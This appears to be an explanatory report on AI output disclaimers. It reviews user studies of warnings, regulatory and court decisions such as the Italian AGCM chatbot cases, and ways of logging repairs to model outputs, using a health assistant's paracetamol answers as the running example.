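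In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people about 15 exchanges with a health chatbot, seven of which included disclaimers. The disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. This evidence is also weak, because everyone saw the exchanges in the same order, the wording of the disclaimers varied, and the exchanges with and without disclaimers also differed in accuracy and tone. But the survey does show why readers need some help. For a headache with disturbed vision, 36% agreed that advice the researchers had labelled inaccurate was accurate.

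### Measuring what readers do

A better test gives people right and wrong advice at random and records whether they follow it. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, did this with 400 people, who answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. For one group, the advice always ended with the same sentence telling them to verify the information and adapt it to their problem.

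The figures below cover only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, advice counts as "right" if it would have improved the person's estimate, and as "followed" if the person moved almost all the way to it.

| | No disclaimer | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice on logic | 56% | 44% |
| Followed right advice on logic | 66% | 71% |
| Followed wrong advice on jars | 32% | 21% |
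| Followed right advice on jars | 47% | 39% |

On the logic questions, the disclaimer helped people tell right advice from wrong. Bo and colleagues measured this by dividing the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice, so a score of 1 means people can't tell the two apart. The score rose significantly, from 1.17 to 1.62, although the share of correct final answers didn't change significantly. On the jars, people who saw the disclaimer followed wrong advice less often, but it may also have put them off right advice, and the score didn't improve significantly. When Bo and colleagues also counted smaller moves towards the advice as following it, the disclaimer no longer significantly changed how often people followed right or wrong advice on the jars, although people who saw it still moved less far towards the advice overall.

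The changes for right advice could be chance in both tasks, but whether the disclaimer is worth having depends on them. If 20 of the health assistant's 1,000 answers were wrong, the disclaimer would stop people following about two wrong answers and about 78 right ones at the rates for the jars. That would be worthwhile only if following a wrong answer is at least 35 times as bad as ignoring a right one, which could well be true for doses. At the rates for the logic questions, people would again follow about two fewer wrong answers, but they would also follow 49 more right ones. An experiment of this size can't show which result is closer to the truth.

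Another reason for caution in applying the good result to medicines is that Bo and colleagues chose questions people could reason about and left out those that depend on specialist knowledge. They also asked people not to look anything up, so participants could verify an answer only by thinking it through again. That may expose a bad logical argument, but a reader checking the maximum dose of paracetamol has to look in the leaflet.

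Results for the familiar short warning are worse. In the trial *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, 186 medical students diagnosed three invented patients and then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, in favor of the other possible diagnosis. Only one group saw a prominent copy of ChatGPT's standard warning. The warning did not change how much students relied on the advice, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people handle AI errors. Because the cases were deliberately ambiguous, the trial measured whether the warning changed reliance, not whether it helped students reject mistakes.

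*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested the same warning on misleading content. In the first experiment, with 603 people, some read a one-sided article by ChatGPT in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. Readers who then saw "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." agreed with the article's claims as much as readers who saw no warning. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were almost six times as likely if the warning had no effect as if it had one.

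Stronger instructions don't reliably help either. *Interacting with fallible AI* reports four experiments in which some people were told to stay sceptical and check every piece of AI advice. Only one experiment showed a benefit. Overall, performance didn't change, though it tended to get slightly worse.

### The best case for warnings

The largest effect comes from a study of political persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans, who discussed a political question with a model instructed to change their minds. Some first read a short warning that language models make honest mistakes but can also be instructed to persuade, and may present only one side.

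Without the warning, people's views moved towards the model's position by an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale. The warning reduced the change in views by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). When pooled in points instead of percentages, the reduction was about two points, which is modest in absolute terms but large relative to the persuasion. General trust in AI fell by less than one point, which was not statistically significant.

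This is good evidence that a few sentences can make a difference. Unlike "ChatGPT can make mistakes", they give the reader a reason to suspect the content and describe what to look for. They also appeared before the conversation, while Spearing's disclaimer came after the article. No experiment here varied these features one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

The result may not carry over to the health assistant. A person who resists political persuasion can keep the opinion they started with, but someone who asks for a dose usually has no earlier answer to keep. The AI messages in these experiments were also all meant to persuade, so we can't tell from them whether readers would still accept good advice. Orchinik and Rand suggest testing that next. The small change in general trust doesn't answer the question, because trust and reliance can change independently. In both of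 Spearing's experiments, a passage explaining why AI can mislead lowered people's trust in AI-generated information without significantly reducing the influence of the misleading article.

### Specific warnings

In Spearing's second experiment, with 620 people and a new article, some readers learned after the article that fact-checkers had found some of its arguments misleading. They also read a short account of the main criticisms of the theory. This more specific message reduced the article's influence by 0.36 standard deviations, a modest effect. Readers who also saw the general passage about AI held views statistically indistinguishable from those of people who had never seen the misleading arguments.

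The comparison with the short disclaimer is indirect, because the two messages appeared in different experiments with different articles. Still, a message that identifies the specific fault seems much more promising than a general reminder that faults exist. The software can only give such a message if it can detect the specific fault. If it can establish that the dose should be in milligrams, it should correct or withhold the answer rather than print the wrong dose with an accurate warning underneath.

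Adding a specific detail to a warning can do little to help readers. Orchinik and Rand gave some people the general warning and also told them which side the model would argue for. The combined warning reduced the change in views by 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the general warning alone, and the difference was not significant. The general warning had already described the danger, and knowing the model's side didn't help people judge any particular argument.

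Cues that make an answer easier to check fall between a general reminder and a full correction. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the methods they reviewed. Citing sources did better at reducing reliance on wrong answers, while explanations without sources could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the accompanying explanation contradicted itself. The study suggests that software could find and highlight such contradictions. If the assistant gave a daily maximum of 4,000 mg in one sentence and 400 mg in the next, pointing to those two numbers would probably help more than any stock warning. For the ordinary paracetamol answer, a link to the relevant line of the leaflet may help readers more than the `warning`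 field.

### When people see the warning every day

These experiments were short: Bo's participants saw the disclaimer four times, while a regular user of the health assistant might see it hundreds of times. Bo and colleagues expect its effect to fade through alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unfounded, and suggest showing it only where errors are especially likely. Todkar reports signs of "banner blindness", but a top banner on AI texts scored 3.11 for influence, compared with 3.12 for no disclaimer, and a difference that small is not evidence of banner blindness.

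A developer could measure fatigue directly by showing some users the fixed sentence every time and others a warning only on higher-risk topics, then recording how often each group opens the leaflet over several months. The developer wouldn't need to know which answers were wrong, but the leaflet would have to be one click away, which would be an improvement in any case.

Until there is such evidence, developers shouldn't add a warning instead of dealing with a suspected error. AWS's *GENSEC02-BP01 Implement guardrails to mitigate harmful or incorrect model responses*, a guide for developers who use Amazon's cloud, gives two examples of how to handle a response that triggers a guardrail, which are to put a disclaimer in front of it or to refuse to print it. Adding the warning is reasonable for the paracetamol answer that lacks only the warning, because the dose is right and the added sentence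 probably does little harm. If another check suggests that the dose is wrong, the software should withhold the answer, since many readers will follow it with or without the warning.

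## How regulators and courts treat added warnings

A warning may matter legally even if few readers act on it. Some laws require a company to give people certain information, and a sentence inserted by software can meet that requirement. A warning counts for much less under laws about whether the information is correct, what the product is for, or who pays when someone is harmed.

### Was the user informed?

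Italy has produced some of the most detailed decisions on chatbot warnings. Between April and June 2025, its competition authority, the AGCM, opened cases against DeepSeek of China, Mistral AI of France, and Scaleup, a Turkish company whose Nova AI app gives access to other companies' chatbots. It suspected all three of telling users too little about hallucinations, the false or invented statements that language models sometimes produce.

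The AGCM brought the cases under the rules on unfair commercial practices. It treated the choice to use a chatbot as a commercial decision even when the chatbot is free, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. AGCOM's *Delibera 307/25/CONS* (2025), a document from Italy's communications regulator, summarises the charge against Mistral: without adequate information, people would choose the service mistakenly believing they could fully rely on its answers. On this theory, the harm lies in choosing a service without knowing its limits, whether or not any particular answer is wrong, so a warning is a natural remedy.

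According to the AGCM's decision on DeepSeek (AGCM, 2025), the line under the chat box read "Generated by AI, for reference only", and answers on medical, legal or financial topics contained a similar sentence. A validator that only checked for a warning would have passed those answers. The AGCM objected that the wording was too generic and that it appeared in English even when the user wrote in Italian.

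DeepSeek replied that its users were already well enough informed and that no AI company had found a way to eliminate hallucinations. It nevertheless offered new warnings, translated here from the Italian:

| Place | Old warning | New warning |
|---|---|---|
| Below the chat box, at all times | "Generated by AI, for reference only" | "AI-generated content. Always check the accuracy of the answers, which may contain inaccuracies." |
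| Answers on medical, legal or financial topics | "This response is AI generated, for reference only" | "This answer is AI-generated. Check its accuracy." |

The first new warning appears on the sign-up page too, above the registration button. DeepSeek also promised to translate its terms of use into Italian and link to them from the banner.

The software will add the warning inside answers when it detects a sensitive topic, as the health assistant might when answering questions about children's doses. The commitments, set out in DeepSeek (2025), fix the warning's wording and put it at the end of the answer. They don't specify how the software will recognise a sensitive topic, or how many such answers it may miss. The AGCM can easily check the wording where the warning appears, but it would need a sample of answers without the warning to find out whether the trigger works.

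The AGCM accepted the package on 16 December 2025. It called the permanent banner effective because of its wording, language, visual prominence and link to the terms, and said the word "always" and the mention of inaccuracies made the message stronger. It cited no user tests. Since experiments with ChatGPT's similar sentence found no change in how much people relied on the advice, "effective" is best read as "clear".

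According to AGCM (2026), Mistral argued that Italian consumer law did not apply before 29 May 2025, when it began actively promoting its chatbot, Le Chat, in Italy. It also argued that everyone knows AI systems can hallucinate, that its help centre had a page on the subject, and that a pop-up on first use led to its terms of service. Finally, it said in its commitments that the chatbot's answers on health, legal and tax matters already included a recommendation to verify the results and consult an expert.

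The AGCM never ruled on that last point, because Mistral agreed to add a fixed banner anyway. On the web it reads "Le Chat can make mistakes. Check the answers. Learn more." The app has less room, so its banner reads "Possible errors in the answers. Learn more." The AGCM praised both versions as a clear invitation to check the answers. But the app's version doesn't ask users to check the answers, so a validator that looked for such a request would have rejected it.

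Mistral also expanded its terms to warn users not to treat the output as their only source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice. It did not have to add a warning inside answers or promise fewer errors. The AGCM closed the case on 17 February 2026.

The Nova AI case, which closed on 21 April 2026, had a second issue. Users couldn't tell whether Nova combined the answers of several chatbots into something new or just passed them on. No warning on an output could have fixed this confusion about what they were paying for. Scaleup agreed to explain on its homepage and in its terms that Nova passes the answers on, to show what each price plan includes before purchase, and to add a banner about inaccurate answers.

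AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) confirms that all three cases ended without a finding of infringement. The companies were not fined, but their commitments are binding. Breaking them can bring a fine of €10,000 to €10 million, and repeated breaches can lead to a suspension of business for up to 30 days. The AGCM did not decide that the old warnings were illegal, and other companies can't assume that copying the new ones makes them safe.

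Even in Italy, the communications regulator, AGCOM, may take a different view from the AGCM. The AGCM asked AGCOM for an opinion in each case, and each time AGCOM declined, arguing that the chatbots work as search engines and fall under the EU's Digital Services Act, which it enforces in Italy. The AGCM disagreed, and tested the point by typing "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?") into Google and DeepSeek. Google returned results about a Dalida song with that title, while DeepSeek replied that it was well and asked how the user was. AGCOM has reserved the right to act under its own law.

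California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, specifies the warning that clinics, doctors' offices and other health facilities must include when they use generative AI to write to patients about their health. The message must disclose that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human health professional. This notice must appear at the beginning of a letter or email and throughout an online chat. The law exempts messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed.

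The health assistant's stock warning would fail this law if a clinic used the assistant to answer patients:

| | Stock warning | A version with both required elements |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "This is general information. Ask a pharmacist or doctor before you take a medicine." | "AI wrote this message. To speak to a nurse at this clinic, call the number below." |
| Discloses that AI wrote the message | No | Yes |
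| Explains how to reach a person | No, only suggests asking one | Yes, if the number is there and someone answers it |

Software can insert the second text and a validator can check for it, but neither can make sure that anyone picks up the phone.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires both notices and safeguards for companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. An operator must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could take it for a human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind the user, at least every three hours, that it isn't human and that they should take a break. The operator must also maintain a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to crisis services. Inserting text can provide the required reminders but can't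 stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm between them.

A warning can also conflict with what the company says elsewhere. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, explains in *.com Disclosures* (2013) that a disclosure can limit or explain a claim that would otherwise mislead, but can't cure a false one. If the disclosure contradicts the claim, the advertiser has to change the claim. For example, a note that a product doesn't cover children limits the claim "Answers questions about common medicines", but a note that answers may be wrong contradicts the claim "As accurate as your pharmacist", and making that note larger wouldn't help.

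The FTC alleged that DoNotPay advertised a "robot lawyer" without ever testing whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. The FTC's order, finalised in February 2025, required the company to pay $193,000 and barred it from claiming such performance without evidence. A disclaimer on each legal document would not have supplied that evidence.

### Is the output accurate?

DeepSeek's remaining commitment to the AGCM was to reduce hallucinations, including invented legal information and errors in search results or rewritten text. Under its plan, DeepSeek filters low-quality text out of the data before the main training, then trains the model on specially written questions and answers and uses a reward model that penalises hallucinations. Once in use, the model can search the internet, prioritising authoritative sources.

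The AGCM gave this commitment particular weight and called it an experiment in self-correction for AI models. But it didn't require DeepSeek to demonstrate a lower error rate, as PPC Land also notes. The decision refers to lowering the average number of hallucinations "in absolute value", but neither it nor the commitments include a starting rate, a target or a test. DeepSeek has 90 days to carry out its measures and must report that it has done so within 120 days of receiving the decision. It could meet these terms even if its model hallucinated as often as before, provided that it had carried out the measures.

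Some of the steps may not have been new. In its document, DeepSeek writes that it "has built" the question-and-answer pairs, "has optimised" the reward model and "has equipped" the model with live search, which users have to switch on themselves. It also promises to prepare more pairs after training its staff in Italian consumer law, so at least some of the work is new. Without a baseline, though, nobody outside the company can tell which improvements it made because of the case.

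The AGCM wrote that the warnings and translations alone were enough to resolve its complaint, and treated the technical work as welcome but unnecessary. The complaint was about missing information, which gives an authority little basis for demanding a particular error rate.

In principle, data protection law requires more than a warning. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or delete what is wrong. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, set up a taskforce on ChatGPT in 2023. The taskforce's May 2024 report found that OpenAI's transparency measures help people avoid misinterpreting the output but are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy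 standards, says EDPB* (2024).

Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* quotes the taskforce's view that companies must still tell users that generated text, "although syntactically correct, may be biased or made up". That is close to the definition of a silent failure. The taskforce treated this warning as necessary but separate from the duty of accuracy. The AGCM, by contrast, could close its cases on the basis of warnings because it was enforcing only the duty to inform.

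The report contained "preliminary views" while national investigations continued, according to *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, a summary by the law firm William Fry. It was not a ruling against OpenAI, and the taskforce had not yet examined OpenAI's proposals for addressing the problem.

In March 2025 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, complained to Norway's data protection authority about a ChatGPT answer that falsely said a Norwegian man had murdered two of his children. The group argued that a company that publishes false personal data can't escape the accuracy rule by adding a small notice that the answer may be wrong. This is the taskforce's reasoning applied to one person, and it seems right. The notice might persuade a stranger to check the story, but the answer would still say something false about a real man.

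The accuracy rule covers only personal data, so it would not apply to the usual adult dose of paracetamol. It would apply if the health assistant wrongly recorded that a named user had liver disease and therefore lowered the dose. Adding "Check its accuracy" to the answer would leave the false diagnosis in the user's record. The developer would have to correct or delete it, and correction can be difficult when the error comes from the model. Global Relay reports that OpenAI suggests erasure to users when correction isn't technically feasible.

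### What is the product for?

Some rules apply only to certain kinds of product, such as medical devices or regulated financial advice. Developers sometimes hope that the warning "not medical advice" or "not financial advice" will keep their product outside these rules.

In the United States, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges intended use by objective evidence, which includes the product's design and the maker's labels, advertising and other statements. A disclaimer is part of that evidence but doesn't outweigh the rest. In December 2024, for example, the FDA sent warning letters to several online sellers who had labelled weight-loss drugs for research use only. It concluded from the rest of their websites that they were selling the drugs for people to take.

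By the same reasoning, a health assistant that repeats the paracetamol leaflet is closer to a reference book. One that calculates a dose from a patient's weight and kidney function looks much more like a medical device, even if every answer ends with "This is not medical advice". US law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, but only if it is for health professionals who can review the basis for its recommendations, so adding a warning doesn't make software for patients exempt.

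If the assistant is a medical device, its maker must also control risks in a set order. The international standard ISO 14971 and the EU's Medical Device Regulation both put safe design first, then protective measures such as alarms, then information for users, including warnings.

Warnings come last because they depend on the reader. Suppose 20 of the assistant's 1,000 answers contain a wrong dose, and half of the users who see a wrong dose follow it. These numbers and the effects below are invented.

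| Measure | Wrong doses shown | Wrong doses followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10 |
| A warning that makes a third of those users check first | 20 | About 7 |
| A check against the leaflet that blocks 18 of the 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | Less than 1 |

The leaflet check also protects someone who reads the answer at three in the morning with a headache and is perhaps the least likely to read the warning. These standards still include warnings because design usually can't remove all risk. For a drug interaction that the leaflet doesn't cover, telling the user to ask a pharmacist may be the only measure available.

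The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) makes a similar distinction between general-purpose chatbots, which it regards as outside its remit, and tools built specifically to give financial advice, which would probably fall within it, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026).

The FCA has asked for warnings on chatbots that it has no power over. In a speech on 19 October, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, Rusu (2026), the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, called for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on the limits of financial information from AI models. The request is not binding, and the FCA set no deadline.

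The warnings would address the mistaken belief that financial information from AI is regulated. In an FCA survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who had investments or were considering them, 44% of the younger respondents believed this. In a separate survey of 5,026 consumers, only 40% knew that they would have no formal recourse over investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool. People who believe they are protected may take more risk and find out only afterwards that they can't get help or compensation (Grice, 2026, *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*).

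A fixed sentence is better suited to telling users that a service is unregulated than to flagging wrong answers. "The FCA does not regulate this service, and you may have no right to compensation" is equally true of every answer, so the software doesn't have to guess which ones need it. The FCA could measure whether the warning works by asking the same survey question again, though the warning would not improve the advice itself.

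The boundary of the FCA's remit is in dispute. The Mills Review, a report on AI in retail finance by FCA executive director Sheldon Mills, recommended in July 2026 that the FCA decide within three to six months whether to extend its remit to general-purpose models (The News International, *UK regulator may bring ChatGPT, Claude under its rules*, 2026). *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (Fatchett, 2026) questions the FCA's view that users of such models aren't already receiving regulated advice. The FCA does not currently plan to push for new legislation, its head of consumer investments told Professional Adviser (*FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026).

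If the boundary of FCA regulation moves, a chatbot that now tells users they have no FCA protection could need authorisation, and its disclaimer would then be false. Developers should therefore store such disclaimers where they can edit them quickly, instead of training the model to write them.

### Who is liable?

The best-known case in which AI disclaimers helped a defendant win is *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia state court decided in May 2025. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and ChatGPT falsely described the complaint as accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Riehl soon established that this was wrong and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

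The court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact, partly because OpenAI warned users about errors and ChatGPT had told Riehl that it couldn't open the link to the complaint. Riehl himself did not believe the output. The court also found that OpenAI was not at fault, again giving weight to the warnings and to the company's work to reduce errors. Another reason for its ruling was that Walters could not show any damage.

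The disclaimers helped OpenAI, but the facts were unusually favourable to it. The only reader was a sceptical journalist who had other material on the lawsuit. If a reader had believed the accusation and cancelled a contract with Walters, the same warning would have been a weaker defence. The decision also comes from a trial court, so other courts don't have to follow it.

The reasoning fits the health assistant poorly. OpenAI could argue that nobody should take a chatbot's account of a lawsuit as fact, but a developer who offers an assistant for questions about medicines wants people to take the doses it states as fact, and would struggle to argue in court that no reasonable person would do so.

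The regional court in Hamburg was less forgiving. In September 2025 it issued a preliminary injunction against xAI, whose chatbot Grok had falsely claimed on X that taxpayers funded Campact, a German campaign group. The order doesn't directly contradict *Walters*, because the law and the remedy were different. German courts can order a company to stop repeating a false statement without finding it at fault, so evidence of careful engineering and frequent warnings matters less. Grok's reply was also public, so third parties could read it without having used the chatbot or seen its terms.

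An earlier Canadian case is closer to the health assistant, because the person who relied on the answer was the customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling. The answer linked to a page with the correct rule, which did not allow this. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and saw no reason why a customer should have to double-check one part of its website against another. The tribunal did not base its decision on a general disclaimer, so the case doesn't establish how much one would have protected the airline. But a customer who follows the warning "Check its accuracy" has to do the kind of double-checking that the tribunal did not expect of customers.

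US product liability law often separates failure to warn from defective design. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of that law, a warning is no substitute for a reasonable safer design that could remove the danger, much as under the device standards. Whether a chatbot counts as a product is still contested. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a companion chatbot and a teenager's suicide, but did not decide whether the chatbot was defective.

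Regulated companies are even less able to pass responsibility to others. The FCA holds firms responsible for AI services they buy from other companies. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the regulator reminded firms using agentic AI, meaning systems that act on a customer's behalf, that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. A bank therefore remains responsible for an answer even if it tells customers that another company's model wrote it.

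### Which duties an inserted warning can discharge

An automatically inserted warning can satisfy a duty to inform if it states the right facts in the right place and language, but it can't satisfy a duty about what the answer says or what the product does.

| Duty | Can an inserted warning discharge it? | What else the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users that answers may be wrong | Yes | Clear words in the user's language |
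| Tell patients that AI wrote a message and how to reach a person | Yes | A contact that works |
| Keep personal data accurate | No | A way to correct or delete errors |
| Advertise truthfully | Only by limiting a claim that is otherwise true | Evidence, or a more modest claim |
| Follow the rules for medical devices or regulated advice | No | Compliance, or a different product |
| Make the product as safe as its design allows | No, it covers only the risk that remains | Checks that block dangerous answers |
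| Compensate people whom a wrong answer harms | No, though it may help in defending a claim | Fewer wrong answers, and perhaps insurance |

For the duties in the first two rows, it is better to add the text with a fixed rule than to regenerate the output. A model that writes the warning itself may turn "Always check the accuracy of the answers" into "for reference only", which is roughly the wording that the AGCM found too generic. The developer should also get the text from someone who knows which law applies, since a validator will accept whatever sentence it has been configured to match.

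## Recording what the model wrote and what software changed

When the health assistant's software inserts a stock warning, the message doesn't show that the model wrote the dose and the company wrote the warning. Anyone who later investigates a complaint or evaluates the model's performance needs the message's provenance, a record of which parts came from the model, which came from software or people, and in what order.

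### Is a repaired output still the model's?

Whether the model wrote all of the final text depends on the repair. Removing a code fence leaves only words the model wrote. Inserting a warning keeps the model's words but adds text from another source. Changing "tablets" to "mg" replaces the model's unit with a different one, which readers will assume the model wrote.

A record of who wrote each word can still miss what the software changed. When a rule closes the brackets on a truncated list of interacting medicines, every word comes from the model, but the software has made the list look complete. Masking is even harder to classify, because the model picks each token but only from those the software allows. In the invented unit-field example, the mask removed 90% of the model's probability, and the finished output doesn't show this. A developer who runs the decoding software could log how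 much probability the mask removed at each step.

A workable rule is to judge the model by its raw output and the product by what the user receives.

Authorship (who or what wrote the text) is separate from integrity (whether the file has changed since a particular moment). A message can reach the user exactly as the company sent it and still contain a wrong unit that a faulty rule inserted earlier. The history of changes is separate too, because someone can know that software wrote the unit without knowing which rule ran or why. Even a detailed history is of little use if anyone can edit the log undetected.

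### A sufficient record

Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol an adult can take. The model's first attempt has "tablets" as its unit, so the software discards it and asks again. The second attempt has the right unit but no warning, and a fixed rule inserts one. The record of that second attempt could look like this:

```text
Record:            4127-2, 3 December 2026, 09:14:09 UTC
Earlier attempt:   4127-1, rejected because dose_unit was "tablets"
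Model:             example-model-2026-10-01, temperature 0.7, no masking
Stop reason:       end of output
Prompt and schema: dose-prompt v14, answer-schema v6

Raw output:
{
  "answer": "The usual adult dose of paracetamol is 500 to 1,000 mg every four to six hours, and no more than 4,000 mg in 24 hours.",
  "dose_unit": "mg",
  "sources": ["Patient leaflet for paracetamol"]
}

Validator errors:  "warning" is a required property
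Repair rule:       insert-warning v3
Difference:
[{"op": "add", "path": "/warning", "value": "This is general information. Ask a pharmacist or doctor before you take a medicine."}]

Recheck:           passed answer-schema v6
Delivered text:
The usual adult dose of paracetamol is 500 to 1,000 mg every four to six hours, and no more than 4,000 mg in 24 hours. This is general information. Ask a pharmacist or doctor before you take a medicine.
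```

The record uses JSON Patch, a standard notation for changes to a JSON document, to show how the delivered output differs from the raw output. Applying the patch to the raw output should produce the object that the delivered text represents, so a program can check every record for missing changes. If two rules run on the same output, each needs its own patch, because the second may change or undo what the first did.

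The version numbers are useful only if the company keeps the old versions. A provider may update a model without changing its public name, so the log should record the most exact identifier the provider returns.

Some tools produce part of this record. According to Guardrails AI's *LLM Error Handling and Retries*, Guardrails logs each failed validation in a history before it takes the corrective action. The developer still has to get the prompt version, the rule version and the delivered text into the same record.

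Keeping these records can expose private information. The questions may reveal people's illnesses, and if a validator rejects an output because it contains someone's address, the log still contains the address. The company should limit who can read the raw outputs and set a date for deleting them. It can keep counts of errors and repairs for longer, since those needn't identify anyone.

### What the final text can't show

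If the company stores only delivered outputs, it may blame the model for an error that a repair rule caused. For example, a delivered output might have "one or two tablets" in the answer and "mg" in the unit field, even though the model wrote "tablets" in that field. The raw output would show that the rule made the change. A better prompt wouldn't help. The company would have to withdraw the rule and find every other answer it had changed, which requires the rule's name and version in each record.

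Raw outputs also let a developer test a new rule on old failures. Verma could rerun the validator on failed outputs to measure how many fenced ones had another fault and how many length failures would disappear under higher limits.

Rejected attempts need records for much the same reason. If Verma had kept only accepted outputs, the records for Claude Haiku 4.5 would have shown 451 valid objects and no sign of the code fences on its first attempts. They would also have left out the 24 cases that never passed, which are the ones most worth reading.

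Sometimes the rejected attempt is the better one, as with the dose in mg/kg/hour, and a pharmacist who reviews the case will need it.

### Recording a failure instead of guessing

*PEARL* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that logs its repairs and records where a repair would require a guess. The task is to turn a scientific paper's reasoning into a graph. Each node is a statement, and each arrow has one of six labels for its part in a deduction, a generalisation or an explanation. The models' graphs often had syntax errors, invented labels, or several final conclusions where the format allows one.

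PEARL first uses a lenient parser, which recovers only statements and arrows in the model's output. Fixed rules then replace variant labels with the standard ones, delete duplicates and remove arrows that lead nowhere, and the software records every operation. If the graph could meet the format only through an unsupported inference, PEARL records a typed failure, which is labeled with its cause. The health assistant could do the same with "tablets" by recording "strength of tablet unknown" and leaving the unit unchanged.

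After that, judges assess each reasoning step. PEARL revises the steps they reject, and the judges then assess the revised graph. Su and colleagues tested the system on 350 graphs, 70 from each of five models. To pass, a graph needed perfect scores for coverage of the paper's content and for the correctness of its reasoning steps.

| | Graphs that passed | Average score for content | Average score for reasoning |
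|---|---|---|---|
| Before judge-guided repair | 0 of 350 | 0.827 | 0.339 |
| After judge-guided repair | 300 of 350 | 0.896 | 0.906 |

GPT-5.2 did best, with 68 of 70 graphs passing, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the fewest passes, with 53.

Structural repair alone did not increase the number of graphs that passed. One raw graph passed before any repair, and none passed after the structural stage. The gain came from the judges' feedback. Because the same evaluation procedure produced the final scores, some of the gain may reflect graphs that suit those judges. A separate program, MiniCheck, tested whether the cited sentences supported the statements in the graphs. It found support for 58.4% of statements before the judge-guided stage and 55.7% after it. Su and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly because the graphs contain different statements, but the figures provide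 no independent evidence of improvement.

The labels on the 50 remaining failures are more directly useful to a developer. In 31 cases, PEARL had no reliable link to the source from which to start a repair. Another 13 graphs did not meet the final standard, four got worse, and two failed the last judgment. Su and colleagues conclude that more rounds of judging would do little for the largest group, which needs better source links at an earlier stage. They could not have concluded this from the total number of failures alone. The study didn't compare PEARL with a version that kept no log, so it doesn't measure how much the records helped.

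### Do repair rules hide changes in the model?

Brady (2026) argues in *Springdrift* against repairing malformed JSON at all, because repair rules pile up as special cases and "silently accept drift in output format". Suppose that the health assistant's model starts to write `unit` where it used to write `dose_unit`, and a month later puts the unit inside another object. A developer who adds a rule for each variant will see every output pass. To avoid this, Springdrift, a system for running an AI assistant continuously over weeks, has the model write XML, validates it against a formal schema, and retries with the error message if validation fails.

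Retries can hide drift too. If the model's format changes but the second attempt usually passes, the user still gets a valid output and the company pays for more calls. Springdrift also cleans the response before validating it, so it doesn't avoid repair completely. A strict JSON schema that permits no extra fields would catch the same change of field name without XML.

Developers can respond to Brady by counting the repairs. Suppose a rule normally changes 20 of the assistant's 1,000 daily outputs, or 2%. If the outputs are independent, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), about 4.4. A day with 40 repairs is more than four standard deviations above normal, so something has changed, either in the model or in what people ask. The developer needs a separate count for each rule, because a rise in one can go unnoticed in the total. The counts must also include changes that libraries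 make by default, such as Pydantic's type conversions, which don't appear as errors.

Neither side has measurements to support its position. Brady cites drift as a reason for a design choice but gives no rates, and Springdrift's trial covered one assistant with one operator over 23 days. The reply is based on arithmetic. Someone could test both claims by running the outputs of successive model versions through the same rules and checking how soon each change in format appeared in the counts.

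Still, the reply seems stronger. The drift goes unnoticed because nobody records the repairs, and logging them fixes that while still allowing safe repairs, such as removing a code fence. Springdrift would be well suited to counting repairs because it records every model call in append-only files.

### What an edit does to a hash or signature

A log of changes is more convincing if an outsider can check that nobody altered it afterwards. The basic tool for this is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file. Even a tiny edit to the file produces a completely different hash. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

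Anyone who edits a file can also calculate a new hash for it, so a hash stored beside the file gives little protection. A digital signature solves this. The company signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the file is the one the company signed.

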